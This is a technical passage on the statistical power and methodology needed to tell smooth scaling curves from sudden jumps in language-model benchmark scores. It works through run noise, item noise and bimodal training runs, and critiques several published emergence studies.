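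These calculations assume that many of the models lie on the steep part of the curve. Suppose the alternative to a jump is a logistic that rises from 10 to 90 per cent of the way up over half a decade, roughly a threefold increase in size. Five sizes spaced an eighth of a decade apart across that range would score 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent of the way up, whereas under a jump all five would score at the bottom or the top. If only two sizes lie in that range, an analyst can match any two intermediate scores exactly by adjusting the logistic's midpoint and slope, which leaves no data to check its shape.

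The GPT-3 series never has more than two models within a 3.2-fold range of sizes. Adding models at either end of the series would improve the estimates of the curve's floor and ceiling but reveal little about the rise between them.

### Test items

The number of questions matters most near the floor of the curve, where an analyst wants to know whether a model has begun to do better than guessing. On a test with four options per question, distinguishing a true accuracy of 30 per cent from the known chance level of 25 per cent takes

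N = [1.96·√(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84·√(0.30 × 0.70)]²/0.05² ≈ 610 questions.

Distinguishing two models with accuracies of 25 and 30 per cent takes about 1,250 questions per model if each answers its own set, because both scores contain error. Halving the difference to 2.5 points would roughly quadruple the number of questions needed. The software library described in *evalci* (2026) performs this calculation and can also simulate models that tend to get the same questions wrong. Its documentation cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that language-processing test sets of standard size are too small for many of the effects that papers report as significant.

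The usual standard error is misleading at the bottom of the curve, where a model may answer none of N questions correctly. The variance of the model's score is p(1 − p)/N, where p is its true accuracy. Replacing p with the observed accuracy of zero gives a variance of zero, as if the score were exact, but p could still be well above zero. The chance of N wrong answers in a row is (1 − p)^N, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 3/N. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is therefore about 3 per cent for 100 questions and 0.15 per cent for 2,000.

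A row of zeros on a short test is weak evidence that a curve is flat. With 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 1 per cent scores zero 37 per cent of the time, so accuracy could rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent while the scores stay at zero. The PassUntil method can measure such low rates by sampling answers repeatedly. Short tests also cause problems when scores are above zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the normal distribution are suitable for benchmarks with thousands of questions but inadequate below a few hundred.

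When models A and B answer the same questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)]/N,

where Var and Cov are the variance and covariance of the scores on single questions. The covariance is positive when the two models tend to find the same questions hard. With a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the 1,250 questions in the example above to about 625. Miller gives a similar calculation for graded scores, in which 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference with 80 per cent power. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang (2025) in which paired analysis was several times more powerful than unpaired analysis.

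Sampling several answers to each question also helps when a model's answers vary. In another of Miller's examples, which uses a 198-question test, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More answers to the same questions don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions, so further sampling helps little once most of the remaining error comes from that choice.

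Related questions reduce precision more in some tests than in others. The benchmark MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that its true standard error was 1.88 times the simple one, so its 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. For the reading test RACE-H, the factor was only 1.10. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. If so, a study planned on those figures would need about three to six times as many questions as planned.

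To account for both pairing and grouping, an analyst can resample whole groups of questions, rescore every model on the same resampled set, refit the curves, and repeat. The parametric bootstrap described earlier draws each model's answers independently, which usually overstates the item noise in the differences between models.

### Why more items do not replace more runs

If an analyst trains R models at one size, the variance of their average score is approximately

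s² = τ²/R + p(1 − p)/N,

where τ is the standard deviation of the run noise. (Different runs at one size answer the same questions, so the formula conservatively assumes that repeating the training does nothing to reduce item noise.) The number of questions appears only in the second term. For one run at 50 per cent accuracy, the two terms are equal at 2,500 questions if τ is 1 point, at 625 if it is 2 points, and at about 280 if it is 3 points. Even an infinite number of questions beyond that could at most halve the variance.

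In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in practice. They scored models on random subsets of six benchmarks and measured how well each subset separated good models from poor ones relative to the noise between training checkpoints. This measure improved on all six benchmarks as the subsets grew to about 1,000 questions, but on some it improved little after that. A 300-question subset of the science test ARC-Easy had less checkpoint noise than an automatically generated test with about 30,000 questions.

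A large test can even mislead an analyst who ignores run noise. Suppose eight models have accuracies near 50 per cent, their expected scores lie exactly on a smooth curve with two constants, and τ is 2 points. The analyst fits the correct curve and checks its fit with a test that allows only for item noise:

| Questions per model | How often the test rejects the correct curve |
|---|---|
| 200 | 15 per cent |
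| 2,000 | 81 per cent |
| 20,000 | more than 99 per cent |

With enough questions, the test would also reject a simple curve with a jump, so an analyst who checks only the smooth curve, or who keeps adding breaks until the fit is acceptable, will report breaks that would not appear in another set of training runs.

### Runs that fall into two clusters

The calculations so far assume that repeated runs scatter evenly around one average. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training hundreds of small models. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards, and were tested on 40-digit numbers. In another, they learned to count from one number to another and were tested on sequences longer than any in training. Models of the same size differed only in their random seeds, with 200 seeds per size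 for addition and 250 for counting. The researchers varied depth and width separately.

At many sizes, some models generalised well to longer inputs and others hardly at all, with few in between. As addition models grew, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high, while the mean and the share of models with an accuracy above 20 per cent rose more gradually. Across sizes, the accuracy for a single seed could jump suddenly or follow a nearly straight line. This has little to do with the seed itself, because the same seed number gives unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes.

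In the terms used here, f(x) is the average over endless training runs, so a jump in one seed's curve need not be a jump in f(x). Suppose the chance of landing in the upper cluster rises from 0.3 at one size to 0.7 at the next. With one run at each size, the results are:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 49 per cent |
| Succeeds | Fails | 9 per cent |
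| Same outcome for both | | 42 per cent |

About half of such studies would show a jump equal to the full distance between the clusters, although the true average rises by only 40 per cent of that distance. Testing more model sizes does not solve the problem. If the chances of success at five sizes are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, one run per size produces a single clean jump from failure to success 57 per cent of the time. Most of the other series go up and down.

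Zhao and colleagues did find one kind of abrupt change in the addition task, where the upper cluster appeared once the models reached three layers or two attention heads per layer (parallel units that relate the words in a text to one another). They interpret this as the minimum capacity for learning the task, well below the size at which most runs succeed. The share of successful runs also changed sharply between two and three layers. But a model can't have two and a half layers, so these data can't be used to tell whether the share jumped or rose steeply but continuously.

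They also tested language models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Training many such models from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the final attention layer and the output layer to new random weights and continued training. The data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used 80 reinitialisations per mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for some results from the larger model.

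When 5 per cent of the data came from MMLU, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, one cluster of models stayed near zero and another scored at or above the chance level of 25 per cent. Above 20 per cent, all 80 models scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter models already did so at 10 per cent.

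The researchers used Hartigan's dip test to check that the clusters were real. The test uses the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of runs that score below each value. If the scores have a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. Two clusters create a flat stretch between two steep ones, which no single-peaked distribution can match. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and the closest curve of a single-peaked distribution. The p-value comes from comparing this dip with the dips of samples drawn from a uniform distribution.

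For the 0.5-billion-parameter models at 10 per cent MMLU, the dip test gave p < 0.001. The researchers applied it to the models' test loss, which is continuous, so an accuracy threshold cannot have created the clusters. The distribution of training loss, however, had a single smooth peak.

This is good evidence of clustering at one model size, but the dip test does not measure how the clusters change with scale. The Qwen2.5 experiment covers only two sizes, and all runs at a given size start from the same pretrained network. It shows that models relearning a skill can fall into two groups. This makes it likely, but not certain, that large models also fall into two groups when they first learn the skill.

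Clusters of successful and failed runs are easy to miss with only a few runs. If 30 per cent of runs succeed, three runs all have the same outcome 37 per cent of the time, and ten runs do so 3 per cent of the time. If only 10 per cent succeed, the figures are 73 and 35 per cent. Showing that the chance of success has changed between model sizes takes even more runs. Distinguishing a 30 per cent chance from a 70 per cent chance with 80 per cent power takes about 24 runs at each size.

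### Run noise in larger models

Several groups have repeated the full pretraining of language models, though mostly with models of up to about a billion parameters:

| Suite | Sizes with repeated runs | Runs per size |
|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 5, from 14 to 410 million | 10 |
| DataDecide | 14, from 4 million to 1 billion | 3 for each of 25 data sets, complete only at 1 billion |
| Signal and Noise | 1 billion only | 20, half with new starting weights and half with a new data order |

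*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figure in accuracy points. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points on most tasks for some of the 25 training data sets. This is an upper figure, not an average, and it is imprecise because it was estimated from three runs. With three runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. With ten runs, the interval is 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Pooling all 25 data sets would give a much more precise figure if their run noise is similar.

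DataDecide's sizes are also closer together than GPT-3's, with an average gap of 0.18 decades. If the noise in each score were 2 points and the sizes were evenly spaced, a test on 14 models would have 80 per cent power to detect a jump of 6.6 points in the middle of a straight line. But Magnusson and colleagues stopped the repeated runs of all but the largest models a quarter of the way through training, so the suite has only one finished model per data set at most sizes.

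van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found that accuracy was generally consistent between seeds. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, in which the training loss spiked and accuracy fell sharply. A series with one run per size would have had a one in five chance of ending with one of these two models, and could then have shown a downward break at its largest size.

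Models with similar accuracy can still give different answers to the same questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers between seeds and found only moderate agreement at the end of training, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairing the questions may therefore not remove most of the item noise, even between two models of the same size.

Heineman and colleagues looked for a way to measure run noise without extra training. They compared the variation between seeds with the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run. Across benchmarks, the two were closely correlated, with an R² of 0.82 for new starting weights and 0.86 for a new data order. Checkpoint noise is thus a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy. But the two kinds of noise may differ in size, so an analyst would still need some repeated runs to convert one into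 the other. A single run also can't show whether other runs would fail or form a second cluster.

There is little evidence on how much results vary between training runs of larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, but the intermediate checkpoints are not public. A test on the largest models therefore still has to assume how much runs vary.

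### A worked study design

Suppose a research group wants to know whether accuracy on some task jumps by 10 points between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. If the smooth null allowed any steepness, no number of models would be enough to distinguish a jump from a very steep smooth curve. The group therefore restricts the null in advance to logistic curves with a free floor and ceiling, on which parameter count must grow by a factor of at least 3.2 (half a decade) for accuracy to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the way between them. The group needs good reasons for this limit, because the conclusion depends on it.

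The group first trains one model at each of nine sizes, each about 1.8 times the size of the last, to find where the score rises. In this example, it rises between 100 and 316 million parameters. The group uses these pilot runs only to choose the sizes for the main study, because testing for a break on the same scores that suggested it would raise the false alarm rate. All later runs use new seeds.

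| Part of the study | Sizes (millions of parameters) | Runs per size | Total runs | Cost, in runs of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 10, 18, 32, 56, 100, 178, 316, 562, 1,000 | 1 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Around the rise | 100, 133, 178, 237, 316 | 10 | 50 | 2.2 |
| Floor and ceiling | 10, 18, 32, 56, 562, 1,000 | 3 | 18 | 4.0 |
| Total | | | 77 | 7.6 |

These compute estimates assume 100 training tokens per parameter, as in DataDecide, so compute grows with the square of model size. The 50 runs around the rise therefore take less compute than three runs of the largest model. Heineman and colleagues used about 23,000 GPU hours for their 20 runs at 1 billion parameters, or 1,150 each. At that rate, the whole study would take about 8,700 GPU hours. If the rise lay between 316 million and 1 billion parameters instead, the study would take about 27,000.

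This power calculation assumes run noise of 2 points, a test of 2,500 independent questions, and accuracies near 50 per cent. The average of ten runs then has a run error of 0.6 points and an item error of at most 1 point, or 1.2 points together. If the true curve is flat except for a 10-point jump between 178 and 237 million parameters, the best smooth curve that the null allows, with its floor, ceiling and midpoint adjusted to fit, would still miss the scores by a combined 4.4 standard errors. A test at one place chosen in advance needs 2.8, which leaves room to correct for searching over many places. A 6-point jump would fall just short of 2.8 even without that correction.

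The group would compute the p-value with the parametric bootstrap, using the run noise estimated from its own repeated runs. Pooling these runs across the 11 sizes would give the standard deviation of the noise to within roughly 20 per cent, if it is the same at every size. The bootstrap should apply the limit on steepness each time it refits the smooth curve.

The calculation also depends on how the group designs and trains the models. The learning rate and batch size should follow one rule across all sizes, because a badly tuned model's result can look like a break. Depth and width should both grow in small steps, because Zhao and colleagues' results show that a single added layer can change what a small model can learn. A series that adds layers at only a few sizes could show jumps at those sizes.

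If the ten runs at some size fall into two clusters, the power calculation no longer holds. If the clusters are 40 points apart and equally common, the standard deviation between runs is 20 points, and even the average of ten runs has a standard error of more than 6 points. The group should then analyse the share of successful runs, and train 14 more models at each of the two sizes next to the suspected break. This brings the total to 105 runs, but the extra compute is only about that of 1.2 runs of the largest model. The added runs would be enough to detect a rise in the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7. Whether that chance jumps again depends on how steeply it rises, so the test needs a separate steepness limit for it.

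The design is feasible only because the models are small. If every model were ten times as large, the largest would still have only 10 billion parameters, but the compute would grow a hundredfold, to about 870,000 GPU hours. That is slightly more than Magnusson and colleagues used for all 1,050 models in DataDecide.

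## What studies found when they fitted or tested scaling curves

Researchers who use public models avoid the cost of training but are limited to the sizes the developers chose, usually with one training run at each size. Two studies from 2024 used public models. One tested four models for emergence and found none. The other pooled 77 models and found smooth curves on tasks where earlier work had reported emergence.

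### Four models and a straight line

O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, looked for emergence in three programming tasks. They tested four sizes of the code-writing model CodeGen1-Multi, with 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters. The models had to fix bugs in Java methods, translate Java into C#, and describe a code change in English, with 100 test cases per task. They tried three prompts for bug fixing, five for translation and one for the descriptions. They scored the answers by exact match and by versions of BLEU, a metric that gives partial credit for overlap with a reference answer.

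Their procedure, EmergentEval, fits a straight line to the four scores and measures how far the scores lie from it, using either the mean absolute error (the average size of the residuals) or the root mean square deviation. If this distance exceeds 0.10, on a scale where a perfect score is 1, the procedure classifies the ability as emergent. O'Brien and colleagues chose the cut-off before testing, by generating artificial smooth and emergent curves and picking a value that roughly separated them. They liken the distance to a p-value, but it is not a probability, so the cut-off has no known false alarm rate.

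Nearly all the results were far below 0.10, and O'Brien and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of emergence. But the cut-off is so high that the procedure would have missed most jumps. Suppose the three smaller models score zero and the largest scores Y. The horizontal axis shows the plain number of parameters and not its logarithm, so the largest model lies far to the right of the others and largely determines the slope. With x in billions of parameters, the best line is

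−0.178·Y + 0.0678·Y·x.

At 16.1 billion parameters, this line reaches 91 per cent of Y. The four residuals are 0.154·Y, −0.005·Y, −0.236·Y and 0.087·Y, which give a mean absolute error of 0.120·Y and a root mean square deviation of 0.147·Y. The largest model's score would therefore have to jump from 0 to 83 per cent to reach the cut-off for mean absolute error, or from 0 to 68 per cent to reach it for root mean square deviation.

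The table gives the height that a jump needs, in percentage points, if the score is zero before it and constant after it.

| Place of the jump | Mean absolute error | Root mean square | Mean absolute error, log axis | Root mean square, log axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million to 2.7 billion | 30 | 28 | 57 | 52 |
| 2.7 to 6.1 billion | 39 | 33 | 44 | 35 |
| 6.1 to 16.1 billion | 83 | 68 | 33 | 31 |

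As the table shows, the procedure is least sensitive to a jump at the largest size. It would miss a sudden 60-point jump there. The plain axis can also cause false positives. If a score starts at zero and gains the same number of points with every tenfold increase in parameters, it forms a straight line on the usual logarithmic axis, but EmergentEval would call it emergent once the total gain passed 58 points on the first measure or 55 on the second.

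For code translation, the negative result was almost inevitable. BLEU scores stayed below 0.2, and scores on CodeBLEU, a variant that accounts for code structure, stayed below 0.3. If four scores never decrease and never exceed 0.3, their mean absolute error cannot reach 0.10, wherever the rise occurs. Their root mean square deviation could just reach 0.10, but only if almost all of the rise came between the two smallest models.

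The paper's formula for the root mean square deviation is also wrong, because it divides by the number of models outside the square root instead of inside. With that formula, even a leap from 0 to 100 per cent at the largest model would give only 0.074. The results in the paper's tables fit the usual formula, so the mistake seems to affect only the printed equation.

The second error is in the worked example, where the four exact-match scores are 0, 0, 0 and 0.01. The paper gives the fitted line a slope of 0.007 instead of 0.0007. The printed line would be correct if the last score were 0.10. The example therefore reports a mean absolute error of 0.032 instead of 0.0012. The results table has the correct value, and either value of the mean absolute error is far below the cut-off.

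A cut-off with a known false alarm rate would have been lower. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 50 per cent, item noise is 5 points. If the true curve is a straight line and item noise is the only error, the root mean square deviation exceeds 0.061 in 5 per cent of cases and 0.10 in only 0.03 per cent. But a cut-off of 0.061 would still require a leap of about 42 points at the largest model, so four models on a plain axis are too few even for a calibrated test.

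It takes much less data to test whether an ability is present in the largest model and absent from the smaller ones, which is how Wei and colleagues define emergence. If the largest model solved three of 100 problems and the other three models solved none, the p-value for equal accuracy would be about 0.015. In the actual exact-match results for bug fixing and translation, models of every size solved almost nothing, so the results can't show how the ability would appear in a larger model. O'Brien and colleagues mention a similar limit, noting that earlier reports of emergence concerned models with tens of billions of parameters or more.

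EmergentEval flagged two results, both of them drops in performance. The researchers had altered the bug-fixing problems, for example by replacing placeholder names with realistic text, to test whether the models could handle the change. With one of the three prompts, the root mean square deviation was 0.104 for BLEU and 0.115 for CodeBLEU, because the largest model wrote single-line comments instead of code. Further inspection suggested that the model would have gone on to write code over several lines, but the test harness expected everything on one line, so the drops were probably due to formatting rather than a loss of ability.

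The study is weak evidence against jumps in these models and even weaker evidence about language models generally. O'Brien and colleagues go further, writing that their result supports the view that emergence may be an illusion.

### A sigmoid against a power law

A badly chosen null hypothesis can also make a positive result almost inevitable. *Phase-Transitional Scaling*, a paper on the NeurIPS conference website, treats certain emergent abilities as phase transitions and describes each with a sigmoid that has a threshold and a sharpness. According to the abstract, experiments on 12 capabilities supported the sigmoid in 47 of 48 comparisons, and it predicted new results four times as accurately as power laws did.

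Those results do not show a discontinuity, because a sigmoid is smooth at any finite steepness. A power law is also a very weak alternative to compare it with, since it cannot produce an S-shaped curve. On GPT-3's two-digit addition scores, a power law with a constant leaves a residual sum of squares of about 700, compared with 25 for the logistic with a free floor. A sigmoid would also fit better than a power law if the true curve were a step, because a very steep sigmoid is almost a step. The sigmoid's better fit therefore does not distinguish a smooth rise from a jump.

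The same weakness affects the predictions. A power law fitted to the seven smaller GPT-3 models predicts an accuracy of roughly 60,000 per cent for the largest, because it has no ceiling and continues the steep rise seen up to 13 billion parameters. Almost any curve with a ceiling at 100 per cent would do better. It would be more informative to compare the sigmoid with the same sigmoid plus a jump.

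The abstract also reports that curves from different architectures collapse onto one shape, which explains 94 per cent of the variance. Such a collapse shows that the curves have a similar form, but not that they are abrupt. For example, if every curve is logistic, with its own slope b and midpoint c, plotting the scores against b(x − c) puts them all on one curve, however gentle the originals were.

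One of the paper's theoretical arguments comes from the physics of finite systems, which change smoothly even at a phase transition. The change becomes abrupt only in the limit of infinite size, so evidence for a transition in this sense would be a change that keeps getting sharper as the system grows. The abstract relates the threshold to the complexity of the data (R² = 0.89) and the sharpness to training dynamics (R² = 0.76), but neither relationship implies that the sharpness grows without limit.

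### Seventy-seven models on one axis

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that a family of public models usually has only three to five sizes, too few to tell a steep sigmoid from a jump. Plotting many families together against training compute does not help much, because some families are more capable than others at the same compute.

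They therefore replaced compute with a measure of general capability. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. They used principal component analysis to reduce these scores to a few weighted combinations. The first combination accounts for nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and the first three together account for about 97 per cent. Within a family, the first combination rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

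For each task they then fitted a logistic curve,

ln(Y/(1 − Y)) = β₁·PC₁ + β₂·PC₂ + β₃·PC₃ + α,

where Y is the accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing scores zero, and PC₁ to PC₃ are a model's values on the three combinations. To make the axis easier to read, they converted the right-hand side into the compute that a model from Meta's Llama 2 family would need for the same result.

The main test used four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the first two, the researchers fitted the curve to the 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then used it to predict the performance of the other 30. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that because too many of the 47 models had near-perfect scores.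 They also left the mathematics benchmark GSM8K out of the capability measure because it may test the same skills.

The widths in the table are 4.39/b, where b is the slope of the published curve. The errors are the square roots of the mean squared errors in the first version of the paper, from May 2024. A later correction changed the results slightly.

| Task | Slope per decade | Decades from 10 to 90 per cent | Typical error on held-out models, capability axis | Typical error, compute axis |
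|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 2.00 | 2.2 | 5 points | 11 points |
| Persian questions | 2.32 | 1.9 | 5 points | 10 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 5.50 | 0.8 | 13 points | 27 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.22 | 2.0 | 11 points | 33 points |

Three of the four rises are gradual, each taking about a hundredfold increase in compute. Subtraction is much steeper, but its score still takes about a sixfold increase in compute to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. That rise would fit between the two largest GPT-3 models, which differ in compute by a factor of about 13.5. The comparison is rough, because Llama 2 and GPT-3 models do not get the same results from the same compute.

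Ruan and colleagues fitted only smooth curves, so their small errors are not a formal test for a break. A test on their data could also easily miss a moderate jump in the middle of the rise, even if the analyst knew where to look. The curve for subtraction was off by about 8 points on the smaller models used for fitting. With that error and 77 evenly spaced models, the rough formula for a steep sigmoid from the discussion of sample size implies that a jump must be about 29 points to be detected with 80 per cent power.

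Pooling families could hide jumps. If each family jumped from 0 to 100 per cent at its own level of capability, the average would still follow a smooth sigmoid. Individual models, however, would score near 0 or 100 and usually lie far from the fitted curve. The 5-point error for word unscrambling practically rules this out. The evidence is weaker for subtraction because the curve already reaches 96 per cent at the capability level of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Many held-out models therefore lie near the ceiling, where there is little left to predict.

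The capability axis also depends on the task, because the three weights are fitted to that task's scores. For subtraction, the multilingual common-sense test XWinograd and the programming test HumanEval have by far the largest weights. If a model's XWinograd score rose by 10 points with everything else unchanged, its predicted subtraction score would rise from 15 to 84 per cent. It is hard to see why a language test should matter so much for subtraction. If one of the benchmarks jumped at the same model size as the task, the task's scores could look smooth on this axis while jumping when plotted against compute.

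Ruan and colleagues varied the number of combinations and the point at which they split the models, and three combinations beat compute and model size in seven of eight set-ups. They also published their formulas before testing them on 20 newer models. Predictions within single families were less successful. Those from the Qwen1.5 family were accurate for one non-arithmetic task but not another, and the same was true of Meta's older OPT family on arithmetic tasks. Ruan and colleagues conclude that such a prediction typically needs at least five models and depends heavily on the case. The pooled curves are therefore better evidence about models in general than about whether any one family has a jump.

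The same method can explain why a technique seems to work only in large models. A common example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt shows worked reasoning for the model to imitate. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the fitted curve has a slope of 1.09 per tenfold increase in compute without the technique and 2.04 with it. At the level of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the technique raises predicted accuracy from 6 to 17 per cent, and at the level of the 70-billion-parameter model, from 17 to 61 per cent. The two curves, neither of which has a break, cross at about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, and below that point the technique brings no gain.

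### Where a score leaves chance level

A score can also change from flat to rising without jumping, which creates a kink in the curve. Proponents of the argument about thresholds in pre-training loss, mentioned earlier, claim that performance follows this pattern, staying at the level of random guessing until the loss reaches the threshold.

Plotting performance against loss instead of compute can't create or remove a break as long as loss falls smoothly with compute, but it changes how steep a rise looks. Suppose the part of the loss that training can still remove is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. Reducing that part by 10% takes about eight times as much compute. A rise that looks sudden when plotted against loss could therefore be spread over a nearly tenfold increase in compute.

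A smooth curve can also seem to have a threshold. For example, scores on a four-option test might follow a logistic curve that rises from 25 to 100 per cent with a slope of 4 per decade of model size. The score becomes distinguishable from guessing roughly where it is two standard errors above 25 per cent, which is 27.7 per cent with 1,000 questions and 25.9 per cent with 10,000. On this curve, each tenfold increase in the number of questions moves the apparent threshold to a model about half the size. If the curve had a real kink, the threshold would settle near it as the number of questions grew, so an analyst can check for a kink by estimating the threshold from random subsets of different sizes and seeing whether it keeps moving.

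A flat stretch need not mean that the models are standing still. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty. On hard questions, performance first fell and then rose with scale. On easy questions, it rose, fell and then improved steadily. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score stagnated before rising sharply. An invented example shows the effect:

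| Model | Easy half | Hard half | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 35 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 32 | 18 | 25 |
| 4 | 45 | 20 | 32.5 |
| 5 (largest) | 60 | 30 | 45 |

The overall score seems to have a kink at the third model, although neither half has a flat stretch. A test for a kink in the overall score would test a sum of two different trends. Fitting each half separately would avoid this, but each curve would be based on fewer questions and have more item noise.

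Wu and Lo also object that studies which fit a sigmoid, such as Ruan and colleagues', usually include models that are already past the threshold, and so do not really predict emergence. On the fitted curves for the four tasks above, a Llama 2 model at the compute limit would score about 9 per cent on word unscrambling, 2 per cent on Persian questions, 16 per cent on subtraction and 18 per cent on multiplication, so most of the rise lay beyond models of that efficiency. But some families do better than Llama 2 at the same compute, so the fit may have included points from higher up the curve. The objection matters less for a test of smoothness, which needs models on both sides of the rise.

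*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a way to predict the scale at which an ability will emerge, using only models below that scale. Finetuning, or further training on examples of the task, makes the ability appear in smaller models, and the size of this shift depends on the amount of finetuning data. Fitting a curve to the shifts and extending it to zero finetuning data gives an estimate of where the ability will appear without finetuning. The method predicted emergence up to four times the training compute (0.6 decades) in advance. Because it assumes that there is an emergence point, a successful prediction doesn't show whether the score has a kink there or a gradual bend.

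### Measuring very low success rates

Some of the uncertainty at the low end of a scaling curve comes from tests too short to detect rare successes. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu and colleagues suggest that apparent discontinuities might stem from this limited resolution. Their method, PassUntil, estimates the probability of a correct answer by random sampling. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* explains that the method's resolution has no theoretical limit because sampling can continue as long as necessary.

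An analyst can estimate a model's small probability p of answering correctly by sampling until it has given r correct answers, which takes about r/p attempts on average. The relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√r, however small p is. With 25 correct answers, the error is 20 per cent, and reaching that many takes about 2,500 attempts if p is 1 per cent and 250,000 if p is 0.01 per cent.

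Low success rates help tell smooth curves apart, because curves that agree at middling rates can differ greatly near zero. The logistic and Gompertz curves for GPT-3's three-digit addition both pass through 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent at 175 billion. At 2.7 billion parameters, the logistic curve gives 0.85 per cent and the Gompertz curve 0.002 per cent. On 2,000 questions, the logistic rate would produce about 17 correct answers and the Gompertz rate almost certainly none. A sudden jump from zero would also produce none at this size, so one answer per question cannot distinguish it from the Gompertz curve. Repeated sampling could, but getting 25 correct answers at the Gompertz rate would take about 1.4 million attempts, or 700 per question.

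Repeated sampling also changes what the analyst measures. Many tests score the model's most probable answer, which can switch from wrong to right when the probability of the correct answer changes only slightly, whereas a sampled success rate changes gradually. A smooth PassUntil curve therefore doesn't rule out a much more abrupt curve for the most probable answers.

Hu and colleagues fitted curves to performance on the tasks that displayed emergence only afterwards, rather than predicting it. They had not extended their predictions to models of 10 billion parameters or more. They propose that what they call accelerated emergence is caused by several specialised circuits inside the network that become active at certain scales. A curve based on this hypothesis fitted the data well, but they describe their validation as "superficial" and say the underlying mechanism remains unknown. Other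 smooth curves, or a curve with a break, might fit the same points equally well.

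## Why most emergence claims rest on visual inspection

Most papers that report emergence do not fit a curve. O'Brien and colleagues write that most studies demonstrate emergence by looking at scaling curves, but they cite only Wei and colleagues for this. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count. The claim is plausible, though, because later work takes its definition and many of its examples from Wei and colleagues, whose main evidence is a set of plots.

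### The eight plots

The main figure in Wei and colleagues' paper has eight panels, one for each task or benchmark, with scores from five model families. The paper lists 13 sizes of LaMDA, eight of GPT-3, four each of Gopher and Chinchilla, and three of PaLM. Neither the figure's caption nor the text mentions error bars, confidence intervals or fitted curves.

For each reported rise, the table shows the two neighbouring model sizes between which it begins, according to the text. The last column gives the ratio of their training compute. If a panel leaves out one of the listed sizes, the gap could be wider.

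| Panel | Task | Sizes on either side (parameters) | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arithmetic | GPT-3, 6.7 and 13 billion; LaMDA, 29 and 69 billion | 1.9; 5.2 |
| B, C | Phonetic transliteration; word unscrambling | About the same as in A | About the same |
| D | Questions in Persian | PaLM, 8 and 62 billion | 7.8 |
| E | TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | Gopher, 7.1 and 280 billion | 43 |
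| F | Grounded conceptual mappings | GPT-3, 13 and 175 billion | 14 |
| G | MMLU (general knowledge) | GPT-3, 13 and 175 billion; Gopher, 7.1 and 280 billion; Chinchilla, 7.1 and 70 billion | 14; 43; 66 |
| H | Word in Context | PaLM, 62 and 540 billion | 8.7 |

In the last four panels, only the largest model in each family scores above chance. A step, a kink and a steep logistic can all fit such data. The logistic need not be very steep. Gopher's two sizes are 1.6 decades of compute apart, so a logistic with a slope of only 2.7 per decade could rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its full height between them.

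LaMDA has the most model sizes, but the amount of training data also changes near the reported threshold. Google trained the 29-billion-parameter model on 132 billion tokens, the 69-billion model on 292 billion and the 137-billion model on 674 billion. The extra data could account for part of the rise in performance. Chinchilla has the same problem, since its largest model was trained on almost seven times as many tokens as the next largest.

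Wei and colleagues say an ability emerges at the scale where the score first rises above chance, which can be well before the steepest part of the curve. They put three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters, where GPT-3 got only 8 per cent of the additions right, although its score rose to 80 per cent at a larger scale.

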